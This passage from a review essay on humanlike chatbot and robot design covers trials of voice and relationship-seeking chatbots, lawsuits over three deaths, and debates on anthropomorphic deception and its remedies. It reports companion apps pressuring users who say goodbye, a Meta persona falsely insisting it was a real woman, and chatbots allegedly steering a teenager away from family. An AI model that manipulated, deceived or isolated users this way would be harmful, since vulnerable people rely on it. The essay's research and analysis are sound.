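People spent longer with the voice chatbots, especially the one with the engaging voice, than with the text chatbot. But for the same amount of use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Fang and colleagues conclude that more humanlike design does not necessarily lead to worse outcomes. This is fair evidence that a more human voice is not always more dangerous, though the differences are tiny.

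The adjustment for time is a problem, however. If a voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, then part of the voice's effect is the extra dependence, and the adjustment removes it. In the paper's model, each unit of daily time went with 0.10 points more dependence. If that unit is a minute and the link is causal, the engaging voice's extra 1.81 minutes would add

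1.81 × 0.10 ≈ 0.18 points,

which would outweigh the 0.11-point advantage in the table. The paper doesn't make the unit clear, so the overall effect could go either way.

The researchers also took their first measurement of dependence after a week of use. Because they adjusted for that measurement, any dependence that developed in the first few days would partly disappear from the results.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. This does not establish that heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers assigned people to text or voice, not to heavy or light use. Lonely people may have talked more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or some other outside change might explain the fall.

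The text chatbot also gave empathetic replies more often than the voice versions, even though it had no humanlike voice. Software that classified the messages rated 47% of text replies as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. To find out whether empathetic replies create attachment, researchers need to vary the chatbot's empathy directly.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

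Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford, did this with a method called a steering vector. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a vector *v* that pushes those numbers towards replies that seek a relationship, then added a chosen amount of it while the model was running:

steered state = original state + λ*v*.

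At λ = +1, the model was at its warmest and most sociable, and it joked, simulated emotions and claimed lived experience. At λ = 0 it behaved normally, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The vector works on the model's internal state, unlike a written instruction, which a user's messages might override.

The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the other half discussed UK policy. The next table compares results for the settings above zero with results for those below zero, on scales from 0 to 100.

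| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

People didn't find the warmer chatbot more helpful, which counts against one version of the masking argument, that people mistake warmth for usefulness. But they did rely on it slightly more. The table also overstates what a designer would achieve by toning down an ordinary chatbot, because it compares the warmer chatbot with models designed to avoid relationships.

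The effects were strongest at λ = 0.5, and people liked the most extreme setting less. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased over time, with the typical 2025 model equivalent to about λ = 0.28. This is worrying because, if the same curve applies to those models, making them a little warmer would increase attachment.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four points. Meanwhile, people's sadness at parting increased, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. The researchers describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern also found in addiction.

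They classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. This number sounds alarming but says little by itself. Wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%, so if the two had nothing to do with each other, the share showing both would be

0.682 × 0.411 ≈ 28%.

The actual figure was lower than that. The random assignment provides better evidence. Roughly 25% of people who used a relationship-seeking model showed this pattern, compared with 21% of those who used a relationship-avoiding one, or one extra person for every 23. When people had emotional conversations with relationship-seeking models, as they do in companion apps, there was one extra case for every 11 people.

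Using a relationship-seeking model for a month had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (a combined measure of loneliness and social connection). The interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so even a fairly small average benefit or harm is unlikely. People felt better immediately after talking to the warmer models, but this effect also shrank over time. The earlier loneliness experiments similarly found relief after each conversation. Together, these results suggest that the relief doesn't accumulate.

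People who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who discussed policy (−0.06 standard deviations). They were no worse off than people in a separate study who had used the chatbot only once, while the policy group was better off. The emotional conversations may therefore have failed to improve emotional health rather than directly harmed it, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies.

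Nobody in this trial used the chatbot for hours each night. The researchers also monitored participants' welfare, which a commercial app may not do. The results are reassuring about moderate use by ordinary adults, but much less so about use by depressed teenagers.

### Companions that object to goodbyes

Some companion apps also pressure people who try to leave. De Freitas and colleagues audited six apps by having GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative, for instance because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

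PolyBuzz replied manipulatively 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, promotes wellbeing and gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%. Flourish also has a humanlike persona, which shows that a friendly companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but the users were simulated. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so a reply that sounds manipulative could be a jealous character staying in role. In logs from other chatbots, only about 12% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye. If those rates apply to the five apps, manipulative replies to a goodbye would occur in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations.

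To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hinting that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
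| Grabbing the user's arm in role-play | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complaining that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Saying the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Saying that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The most effective one works like a television cliffhanger and depends least on the companion seeming human. The plea that relied most on the companion having feelings was the least effective. Part of the increase is almost automatic, because a polite goodbye gives users nothing to answer.

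Human likeness may still explain why so many people were polite to the chatbot. Among those who kept writing, about 43% replied politely, and some reassured the chatbot that it had done nothing wrong. Three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Curiosity and anger explained why they stayed, rather than enjoyment. In a later experiment, people recognised the tactics as manipulative and said they would be more likely to quit the app. These users could evidently see much of what was happening to them, so "masking" is a poor description. The study doesn't show whether someone who had used a companion for a year would see it as clearly.

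### Three deaths

Severe harm is too rare for these trials to measure, so most of what people know about it comes from lawsuits and news reports. Three cases have been especially prominent, and the persona's role differed in each.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using Character.ai. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a May order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises her allegations, which the court had to treat as true at that stage. She alleges that he talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, exchanged romantic and sexual messages with them and wrote that he couldn't go a day without one of them. She also alleges that the characters imitated stuttering and displayed typing dots, that many insisted they were real people, and that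 one asked him to come home to her in his last conversation.

With hindsight, that request reads like encouragement to die, though the software may only have been continuing a love story. A person who knew his state of mind might have recognised the danger. The order also describes other possible causes: a therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, his parents had taken away his phone five days earlier, and he had access to a gun. His mother blames the chatbot for the withdrawal and poor schoolwork that led to the therapy, so these causes may not all be independent of it.

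The court let much of the case proceed but never decided whether Character.ai caused his death. The company agreed to settle this and four similar cases early in 2026, according to Egypt Independent. It had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. When it filed for bankruptcy, its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

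Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards, and that he had been at risk long before he used it.

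Information about methods would be dangerous even from a machine with no personality, so that allegation concerns safeguards more than human likeness. The persona matters to the other allegation, because a boy is more likely to replace his family with something that seems to understand him. The complaint also blames the model's tendency to agree with its users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits against the company that eight state attorneys general announced later, in October 2026.

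Reuters reported the third case in August 2025. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke, had been exchanging flirtatious messages with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona. It repeatedly told him it was real, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set off to catch a train, fell on the way and died of his injuries three days later. Reuters based its account on the chat transcript and interviews with his family, not on a court's findings.

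The persona's contribution is clearest in this case, because the man was travelling to meet a woman who did not exist. His impairment made him easier to mislead, and the fall was an accident that could have happened on any journey. He probably would not have made the trip if the chatbot had told him plainly that there was nobody to visit.

These cases can show how a chatbot might contribute to a death, but not how often that happens or what would have happened without the chatbot. The transcripts are better evidence of what the chatbot said than anyone's memory would be. Among 10 million people with a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, there would be about 1,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of those people would have talked to a chatbot shortly before they died. Similarly, some students credit Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts, but their accounts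 can't show whether the thoughts would have stopped without it.

The trials also don't rule out such harm. If using a companion for a month caused a catastrophe for one person in 10,000, a trial with 2,028 people would have about an 82% chance of including no cases. The same rate among 10 million users would mean 1,000 catastrophes.

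## Whether humanlike design deceives its users

"Big sis Billie" repeatedly claimed to be a real woman, which is deception on almost any definition. Most humanlike cues are less blatant, since a first name or a pair of eyes doesn't state anything. Critics still call such cues deceptive, and their argument usually has four premises:

- A humanlike cue signals that a machine has some capacity.
- The machine lacks that capacity.
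- The user relies on the signal.
- The maker benefits from that reliance.

These are factual claims, although the claim about what machines lack becomes philosophical when the capacity is a feeling. To conclude from them that the maker has done wrong, we also need a moral premise, such as that nobody should profit from a false belief that their product encourages.

Deceiving users is also different from masking risks. Someone may wrongly believe that a chatbot is fond of them and still check its advice about medicines. A soothing voice can lead a passenger to underestimate a danger without conveying anything false.

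| | Robot eyes turn away while a hidden camera records | A chatbot says it missed the user | A chatbot says "I think" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cue signals | The robot isn't watching | It felt the user's absence | It has a view, or isn't sure |
| Is that false? | Yes | Yes, on an ordinary reading | It depends on what the phrase conveys |
| Do users rely on it? | Plausibly | Some probably do | Little sign of it |
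| What the maker gains | Recordings | More use | Perhaps a friendlier product |

The robot's averted eyes are the clearest case, but they don't quite fit the argument. They harm the user because the robot can still see by other means, not because its eyes can't see. The argument needs a second version for cues that conceal a capacity.

A chatbot's claim "I missed you" is a better example of deception. Philosophers dispute whether software could ever feel longing, but a typical chatbot does no computing for a user between that user's messages, so it could not have missed the user while they were away.

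The phrase "I think" is the weakest example of deceptive humanlike design. A person who says "I think the shop shuts at six" is mostly warning that they may be wrong, and a chatbot could use the phrase the same way. If it said "I think" before answers that were right 60% of the time and left it out before answers that were right 95% of the time, it would be telling users something true and useful. If it used the phrase at random, it would mislead them about its reliability. That is a more practical complaint than the one in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026), which says the phrase hides the truth because the system is performing statistical calculations.

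### Missing capacities and hidden ones

The philosopher John Danaher separates these cases. According to Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people attach to such signals, and this serves an ulterior end of the robot or somebody else. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about:

- **External state deception** concerns the outside world, as when a medical robot misrepresents someone's health to sell them treatment.
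- **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks, such as affection.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity that the robot has, such as the camera behind the averted eyes.

Danaher holds that when robots mislead people about the outside world, they should be judged by the same rules as humans. But he argues that a robot's show of feeling is usually not deceptive, a view he bases on what he calls ethical behaviourism. A woman cannot inspect her partner's feelings, so she judges them by what he does. Danaher argues that the lack of a biological body or a brain should not override such evidence, because some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave normally, and nobody dismisses their feelings as fake. So if a robot behaves affectionately in a consistent and complete way, its owner is entitled to treat the affection as genuine.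 This claim is about evidence for feelings and leaves open what feelings are.

The theory is stricter than it sounds because it requires consistency. Danaher says a robot that shows affection and then acts against its user's interests may be a "false friend or conniving companion". The companion apps that expressed devotion and then made users feel guilty for leaving would fail that standard.

Danaher is much harsher on hidden capacities, which he considers a form of betrayal. Friends and family owe each other loyalty because they share a history, and he thinks a company that sells a robot as a companion takes on some of that duty. Secret recording by such a robot would then be worse than the same recording by a website. This argument assumes the friendship is real enough to betray, and many people will reject that assumption. Danaher also mentions a less demanding basis for the duty, the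 loyalty a lawyer owes a client. This seems to fit a chatbot that stores someone's secrets better, because it doesn't depend on whether the two were friends.

Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger use a broader term, "dishonest anthropomorphism", in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019). They build on a principle of honest anthropomorphism from *Averting Robot Eyes* (2017), an essay by Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues on privacy and home robots. As Danaher describes their view, people respond automatically to humanlike features and expect humanlike limits, which makes them easy to exploit with a robot that has, say, infrared vision.

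The term covers both the averted eyes and the phrase "I missed you". It would also cover the dashboard robot that appeared to scan the road but sensed nothing, at least if a company sold one. It doesn't cover a faceless vacuum cleaner that photographs its owner, or the name "Autopilot", because neither misleads through a humanlike cue. Danaher objects that the term groups false shows of feeling with concealed surveillance, which makes the surveillance seem less serious than it is.

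Members of the public partly agree with him. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), 498 people each read one of three stories about a robot and rated its conduct.

| Story | Approval (−100 to +100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A robot lies to an elderly woman about her dead husband | +22.7 | 62.4 |
| A robot expresses pain while moving a heavy object | −39.3 | 60.4 |
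| A housekeeping robot secretly records people in a rental home | −74.6 | 78.3 |

People condemned the hidden recording most, as Danaher would, but they found the robot's show of pain about as deceptive as an outright lie and liked it much less. Ethical behaviourism is about what people ought to believe, so this result doesn't refute it. The study also used only one story for each kind of deception, and secret filming in a bedroom would appal people even without a robot. In that story, 111 of the 161 readers also blamed the property's owner or manager, so the robot didn't distract them from the person behind it. But the readers had been given the facts, which a real guest would not have.

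### Deception without intent

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception depends on what the deceived person comes to believe. Designers often reply that they never meant to fool anyone, but on this view deception doesn't require intent. A moth's camouflage deceives birds although no moth planned it. Some people with dementia take a doll for a real baby and give up their bed for it, although the manufacturer only meant to amuse children. By the same reasoning, someone who believes that a robot loves them has been deceived, even if its makers only wanted to entertain.

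Sharkey and Sharkey argue against Sorell and Draper, who count something as deception only if a designer intentionally makes people believe that a robot is a real human or animal. By that definition, Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people, is not deceptive, because nobody intends them to think it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey think it may still deceive them by creating an illusion of sentience.

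A definition of deception that doesn't require intent can cover chatbots, whose humanlike language comes partly from their training text rather than from anyone's plan. But if every false belief counts as deception, the maker of an ordinary doll is also a deceiver, and calling someone a deceiver no longer implies wrongdoing. Sharkey and Sharkey accept this and say that deception is wrong only when it harms people or society, regardless of who benefits.

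This replaces the premise about the maker's gain with a mostly empirical question about harm. They worry that a family may visit less because a robot seems to keep grandmother company, or that a carer may leave a child with a robot that can't tell whether the child is using scissors for a craft project or putting them in a toaster. They admit the risks to children are speculative, since nobody could ethically raise children with robots to find out. The month-long chatbot trials found little average effect on adults' mental health, but they don't settle the question for children or people with dementia.

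It is also unclear who should be held responsible for an unplanned deception. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, make the perceiver responsible for anthropomorphism and the designer responsible for humanlike features. Sharkey and Sharkey would also hold makers partly responsible for perceptions they should have foreseen. A company could have foreseen that a lonely user would believe "I missed you", but it couldn't have predicted every owner who thinks a vacuum cleaner is sulking.

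### Presenting robots as tools

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) argues that nobody should describe robots as persons or make them responsible for what they do, because people own robots and determine their goals, directly or indirectly. She uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own. She also argues that humanising robots dehumanises real people and leads to poor decisions about resources and responsibility.

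Her concern began with a robot that had a head and a torso. In the Imaginary Worlds podcast *The Robot Uprising*, she recalls her surprise that people felt ethical obligations to what she considered a piece of scrap. They thought unplugging it would be like killing it.

Bryson also helped to write principles for robotics in 2010 at a meeting organised by the EPSRC, a British research funder. Bryson (2016) writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the organisers had not required the document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. Under the fourth principle, designers should not exploit vulnerable users through deception and should make a robot's "machine nature" transparent.

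Her argument requires only that people argue about what a robot did when they should be asking who built it and who chose to use it, even if no one is fooled about its feelings. That makes it harder to rebut than the complaint about fake emotion, but only evidence can show how often humanlike design diverts blame. In the survey story about secret filming, at least, most people looked beyond the robot for someone to blame.

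Presenting a machine as a tool doesn't stop people from trusting it too much either. In the drone experiment, participants changed their answers almost as often in response to a plain box's text verdicts as in response to a humanoid. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, rejects the description of robots as tools. That description does seem incomplete for a chatbot, because people expect a tool to do the same thing every time, and a chatbot may give different answers to the same question.

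### The comparison with fiction

The most popular defence of humanlike design is that users know they are dealing with a machine, so the design deceives them no more than an actor playing a doctor deceives an audience. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares the illusions that machines create to stage magic, which an audience can enjoy while wondering how the tricks work. He treats these illusions as performances in which both the designer and the user take part.

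This defence challenges the premise that users rely on the signal. People can respond to an emotional cue without acting on it, as when a viewer cries over a film hero's injury but doesn't call for help. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whom Danaher discusses, similarly argue that emotional cues trigger immediate reactions that require no false belief. In the six-country trust game, people who knew they were talking to an AI sent no more money to the more humanlike version.

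Selinger, who co-wrote *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, replies in *The Precautionary Approach to AI* (Blog of the APA, 2025) that fiction has boundaries that chatbots lack. Filmgoers know that the monster can't reach them, *Hamlet* is the same whoever watches it, and a film ends. A chatbot adapts to its user, may serve corporate motives that the user can't see, and never has to stop. He concludes that it is much harder to meaningfully consent to a humanlike chatbot than to a film.

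The most important of these differences is probably that a chatbot also answers questions about the user's real life. Someone may treat a character's affection as make-believe and its advice about chest pain as fact, with nothing to mark the change from one to the other. The length of the fiction seems less important, since soap operas can run for decades without deceiving anyone.

People who know they are using a machine may still wrongly expect it to keep a secret, remember an allergy or notice when they are in danger. The comparison with fiction is therefore a good answer to the charge that chatbots impersonate people, but a poor one to the charge that they misrepresent what they can do. It doesn't defend "Big sis Billie" at all, because that chatbot insisted it was a real person, and an actor who insists offstage that he really is his character is deceiving people.

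Researchers could directly test the premise that users rely on a humanlike cue. They could tell some users plainly that the cue is false, for example that a robot's eyes are decorative and its camera is always on, and compare their behavior with that of other users. If the informed users confided less, that would show that people had been relying on the cue. If both groups behaved the same, the deception argument would be much weaker in that case.

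### Useful cues and adjustable human likeness

Another defence is that some cues, such as a robot's glance at the box it will reach for next, make its behaviour easier to predict. Danaher explains that Damiano and Dumouchel judge whether such a cue is true by how well it helps the person and the robot coordinate, not by what goes on inside the robot. On this view, a robot with humanlike eyes can be less deceptive than one with a blank panel.

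That is convincing only if the cue matches the machine's behaviour. Suppose a robot arm reaches equally often for two boxes. A worker who guesses which box is next will be right 50% of the time. If the robot's eyes turn to the correct box in 90% of cases, a worker who follows them will be right 90% of the time. If the eyes move at random, a worker who follows them will still be right only 50% of the time but may feel much surer, and the eyes then mask the risk of a collision.

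Some robots already have decorative eyes. *Why putting googly eyes on robots makes them inherently less threatening* (Tarantola, 2019) describes Marty, a supermarket robot that an American chain planned to put in 172 stores. Marty navigates with lasers, and the company's president said that its oversized eyes were there to make it "a bit more fun". The eyes probably do no harm, but a shopper can't tell from them what the lasers have detected.

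*Humanizing Machines* extends the case for useful cues to language models. It criticises research for concentrating on the risks of human likeness and neglecting benefits such as realistic training for students and better adherence to medical care. It sorts cues into four kinds: perceptual (such as an avatar), linguistic, behavioural and cognitive (such as apparent reflection). Their combined intensity is a parameter, α, that designers can adjust to match the system's competence. The goal is to give users an accurate idea of the system rather than to make it as human as possible.

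This is a sensible aim, but a single α, like a friendly face, stays the same no matter how well the machine does each task. Some cues don't correspond to any competence. Getting better at planning holidays, for example, won't make a chatbot's "I missed you" true. The designer who sets α also usually works for a company that earns more when people use the product more.

Critics of humanlike design don't all want to remove it. Selinger would keep whatever a system needs to do its job and make developers justify the rest. Babel and colleagues propose four levels:

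| Level | What the machine claims | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | Cleaning or delivery robots |
| 1 | Humanlike features, with reminders that it is a machine | Most applications |
| 2 | Goals of its own, by implication | With a strong reason, such as coaching exercise |
| 3 | Feelings or a lasting self | Life-or-death emergencies |

Their example of the highest level is telling a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die". Saying this might save a life, but it could backfire if the person saw through it.

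Both camps want human likeness to suit its purpose. They disagree about what a developer should do when nobody knows whether a humanlike cue helps or harms. *Humanizing Machines* treats human likeness as a resource to explore, while Selinger wants developers to justify it first. More experiments would narrow this disagreement, but it is a moral question how much risk a company may impose on its users while the evidence is missing.

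### Claims and denials about feelings

It is less certain that machines lack feelings than critics often assume. There is no agreed test for feelings in software, and if behaviour is the best evidence available, as Danaher argues, nobody knows enough to flatly deny that machines have them. Such a denial might even be deceptive, because if a chatbot did have something like distress, training it to say otherwise would conceal a state that matters morally.

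Babel and colleagues take inconsistent positions on AI sentience. They say they are agnostic about it, but they also call artificial selfhood "an explicit lie" and write that machines cannot currently have emotions.

One reply is that a language model's talk of feelings is weak evidence because the model learned to talk that way from text written by people who had feelings. A dog's whimper can't be explained that way. Companies also change what their chatbots say about feelings. Selinger reports that ChatGPT once told him it was incapable of friendship. Two years later he asked one of its voice personas whether they were friends, and it answered, "Of course we are!" OpenAI had relaxed its restrictions in the meantime, so the new answer reflects a product decision and isn't evidence that the software had become capable of friendship.

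Another reply is about which mistake would be worse. *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle* argues that treating AI as a being with moral claims is the more pressing danger because it is already causing harm, and cites cases of so-called AI psychosis. Bryson, in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, holds that people should avoid building AI to which they would owe anything. This approach would prevent the problem in future systems, but it leaves open how an existing chatbot should answer someone who asks whether it is sad.

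Although it is uncertain whether a model feels anything, it certainly never bought an air conditioner or spent the weekend waiting for a message. A chatbot could tell a user that nobody knows whether systems like it have feelings, and still say that it wasn't running between the user's visits.

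## Removing or toning down humanlike cues

Developers can train a chatbot not to claim that it missed someone. This is a simple form of de-anthropomorphizing, the deliberate removal or weakening of humanlike cues. De-anthropomorphizing is an obvious remedy for false claims, but there is much less evidence that it makes people more careful. Most users already know they are talking to a machine, and a good chatbot can still seem human without the word "I".

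### Editing a chatbot's replies

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest list of possible edits. The list draws on a review of 20 papers and on rewrites by 350 Americans, who were asked to make chatbot replies seem less human. It has 28 kinds of edit, 13 of which appeared only in the participants' rewrites. Two people read each of the 700 replies, and at least one of them found something humanlike in about 80%.

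Most of the participants' edits were deletions. They cut "I", "my" and "we", claims to have feelings or a past, pleasantries such as "Great!", and apologies and thanks that sounded like a customer service script. Sometimes they added a source or a statement that the text came from an AI.

Suppose someone with high blood pressure asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a bad back. A chatty assistant might reply:

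> Oh no, that sounds miserable! I've had a bad back too, so I really feel for you. I think ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and stop some blood pressure tablets from working properly, so I'd ask a pharmacist first. Do you have any other health problems?

After editing, the reply might be:

> Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and stop some blood pressure tablets from working properly. A pharmacist can tell you whether it is suitable. This reply comes from an AI system, which has no record of your other medicines.

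Removing the chatbot's claim to have a bad back is an improvement, because the claim was false. But removing the final question may not be, because the user's answer might have revealed a stomach ulcer, which can make ibuprofen dangerous.

Other edits could make answers riskier. Participants often deleted information that the user hadn't asked for, including qualifications, because overexplaining suggested a thought process. But the earlier answer about peanut oil was risky because it lacked a qualification.

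Some participants also thought that mistakes made a reply seem human, so they corrected the mistakes. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues connect this to how people tend to expect machines not to make mistakes. If people do expect that, a more mechanical reply might seem more reliable than a chatty one with the same error, so toning down humanlike cues could hide a risk. The study did not test this.

Statements that a system is an AI can also be misleading. When a chatbot claimed to have been a young teenager from 2008 to 2012, one participant changed this to "a young AI", which still gave the chatbot a made-up past.

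Researchers know little about how well such edits work. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed edits to a system's output, only five tested whether the edits made it seem less human. The inventory lists options but doesn't show which of them would change anyone's trust or behaviour.

### Lowering humanlike tone automatically

Nobody can edit millions of replies by hand, so Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, developed an automatic measure of humanlike tone and a way to reduce it. The measure, HumT, uses an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely a text is to follow "he said" or "she said" compared with "it said". For a text *s*,

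HumT(*s*) = log [(P("He said" + *s*) + P("She said" + *s*)) / P("It said" + *s*)].

A greeting such as "Hello!" gets a positive score because people say it more often than things do, while a string of computer code gets a negative score. If GPT-2 assigns the human versions 1.5 times the probability of the "it" version, the score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The scores agreed reasonably well with the judgements of four human readers.

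Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples in which people had chosen between replies. The preferred replies were less humanlike overall, although greetings were an exception. This suggests that developers may be wrong to assume that users want a humanlike tone.

The difference was small, though. In the collection where it was largest, the average scores differed by 0.04, and since e^0.04 ≈ 1.04, the preferred replies were about 4% less humanlike. The replies also differed in content as well as tone. In one published example, a GPT-4 reply explained how to animate something on a web page, while a weaker model's reply was a request for more context. People preferred the GPT-4 reply, perhaps just because it gave them the answer.

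HumT scores correlated strongly with a similar measure of social closeness (*r* = 0.87), which compares how well a text fits a friend or partner with how well it fits a stranger. Lowering the score therefore probably makes a chatbot more distant as well as less humanlike. That may be welcome in a coding assistant but not in a companion for a lonely person.

To lower the score, the researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely and the other less likely. Their version, DumT, used 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less humanlike reply. It made a small Llama model's tone less human and improved its overall result on a standard test of choosing the better of two answers. But training on 500 ordinary pairs improved the result about as much, so the plainer tone was probably not the reason. Parts of the test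 also favour plain language. In one set of maths problems, "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones.

People then compared the two models' replies to 500 prompts. They preferred DumT for 40% of the prompts and the original model for 36%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −4 to +12 percentage points, which rules out a strong preference for the humanlike original but doesn't establish a preference for DumT. Some participants found the original friendlier, while others liked DumT's shorter answers or disliked false emotion. One wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry".

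Plainer language therefore seems to reduce user approval little, if at all. The experiments on warmth also found that training models to be cold didn't consistently make them less accurate. But Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky measured preference and performance, not whether people checked the plainer answers more often.

### Labels that identify an AI

A company can tell people what a chatbot is instead of changing how it writes. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this with 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Each participant talked to the kind of chatbot a campaign might use, which argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and to hide that goal.

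One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

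The label made practically no difference. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter, and the data ruled out anything larger. The label also didn't make people feel meaningfully colder towards the chatbot or see it as more manipulative.

This is probably because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

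Disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its influence. People mentally argued against it more and found it more manipulative. They may have been reacting partly to the secrecy, since the disclosure revealed both the chatbot's goal and its instruction to hide that goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effects of revealing each, and they warn that people might get used to such notices.

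Changing someone's view of a policy differs from getting them to follow medical advice, but the result probably means that disclosures in general are more useful when they tell people something they don't know. A health chatbot, for example, might disclose how often it gets this kind of question wrong.

A label could still help someone who mistakes a machine for a person. The chatbot "Big sis Billie" had repeatedly told the man who set off to meet her that she was real, and many listeners can't distinguish a cloned voice from a human one. An experiment in which nearly everyone recognises the machine can't show how much a label would help people who don't.

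### Reminders and lonely users

Some lawmakers want companion chatbots to regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. In an opinion paper published in February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders could be ineffective or even harmful. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee summarises their argument in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

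Critics of reminding users that a chatbot isn't human point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know this and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because they believe that software, unlike a person, won't judge them or gossip. If confiding then makes them feel closer to it, a reminder could strengthen the attachment it was meant to weaken. In one experiment, people opened up more to an interviewer when they believed a computer controlled it. This supports part of the argument, but the experiment didn't test reminders.

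Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that someone who feels a chatbot is their only support may feel even more alone when it reminds them that nobody is there. They suggest that, in the most extreme case, a reminder might make a suicidal person want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. One young person expressed this wish in a final message, but the message doesn't show that a reminder caused it, so this part of the argument is speculative.

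There is little evidence on either side. A reminder that a chatbot is not human might make someone briefly sad but also prompt them to call a friend, and only a trial lasting several weeks could show which effect was larger. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. Timing also matters, because the same reminder may be harmless during a chat about recipes but cruel just after someone has described a bereavement.

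Toning down a chatbot companion can hurt someone who already relies on it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by a Reddit user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over more than a year. When an update made it colder and more distant, the user felt rejected and grieved for it, despite knowing it was a machine. One person's account can't show how common such reactions are, but it suggests that a company should be gentler when changing an existing companion than when designing a new one.

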